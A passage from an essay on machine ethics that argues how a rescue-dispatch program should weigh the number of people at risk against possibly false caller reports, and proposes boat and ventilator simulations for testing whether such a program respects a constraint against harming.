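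The argument gives much weaker support to the coin toss. Suppose one person is certainly in the north, and a caller reports five in the south, where there may be nobody. Going south saves more people on average unless the report is more than 80% likely to be false. If the caller reports fifty, that threshold rises to 98%. An exaggerated report can therefore mislead a program that counts lives, especially if the program assumes a report of fifty is as likely to be true as a report of five.

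But tossing a coin is never the best response to a doubtful report, because on average it saves a number halfway between what the boat would save by going south and by going north. If the report is credible enough, the boat should go south, and otherwise it should go north. The program should estimate how likely the report is to be true, lowering its estimate for unusual totals, and send a drone or call back when there is time. Capping the total would also limit the effect of a lie, but it would undercount the people at risk in a real catastrophe.

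Ignoring numbers also doesn't make a system hard to deceive, because a dishonest caller can lie about the severity of the harm instead of the number of people. Suppose twenty people will each lose a leg without an ambulance, and one caller falsely reports a heart attack. Under full anti-aggregation, a death outweighs any number of lost legs, so the lie diverts the ambulance from all twenty people, and would do so even if there were two thousand. If the program adds up claims and counts a lost leg as a fifth of a death, the twenty outweigh the false call by four to one.

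A tester can check for both kinds of protection by varying the number of people in need in two simulations. In the first, the boat can reach either sandbank, and the program should send it south when the number of people there rises from one to five. In the second, the program can save the people in need only by taking a ventilator from a patient who is using it, and it should leave the ventilator in place whether there are five people in need or five thousand. If it takes the ventilator to save five, it has no constraint on harming, or one that fails at very small numbers. If it takes the ventilator to save five thousand but not five, the constraint fails at some number in between. A program that never takes the ventilator but ignores the number of people on the sandbanks may never harm anyone, but it is as likely to leave five people to drown as one.
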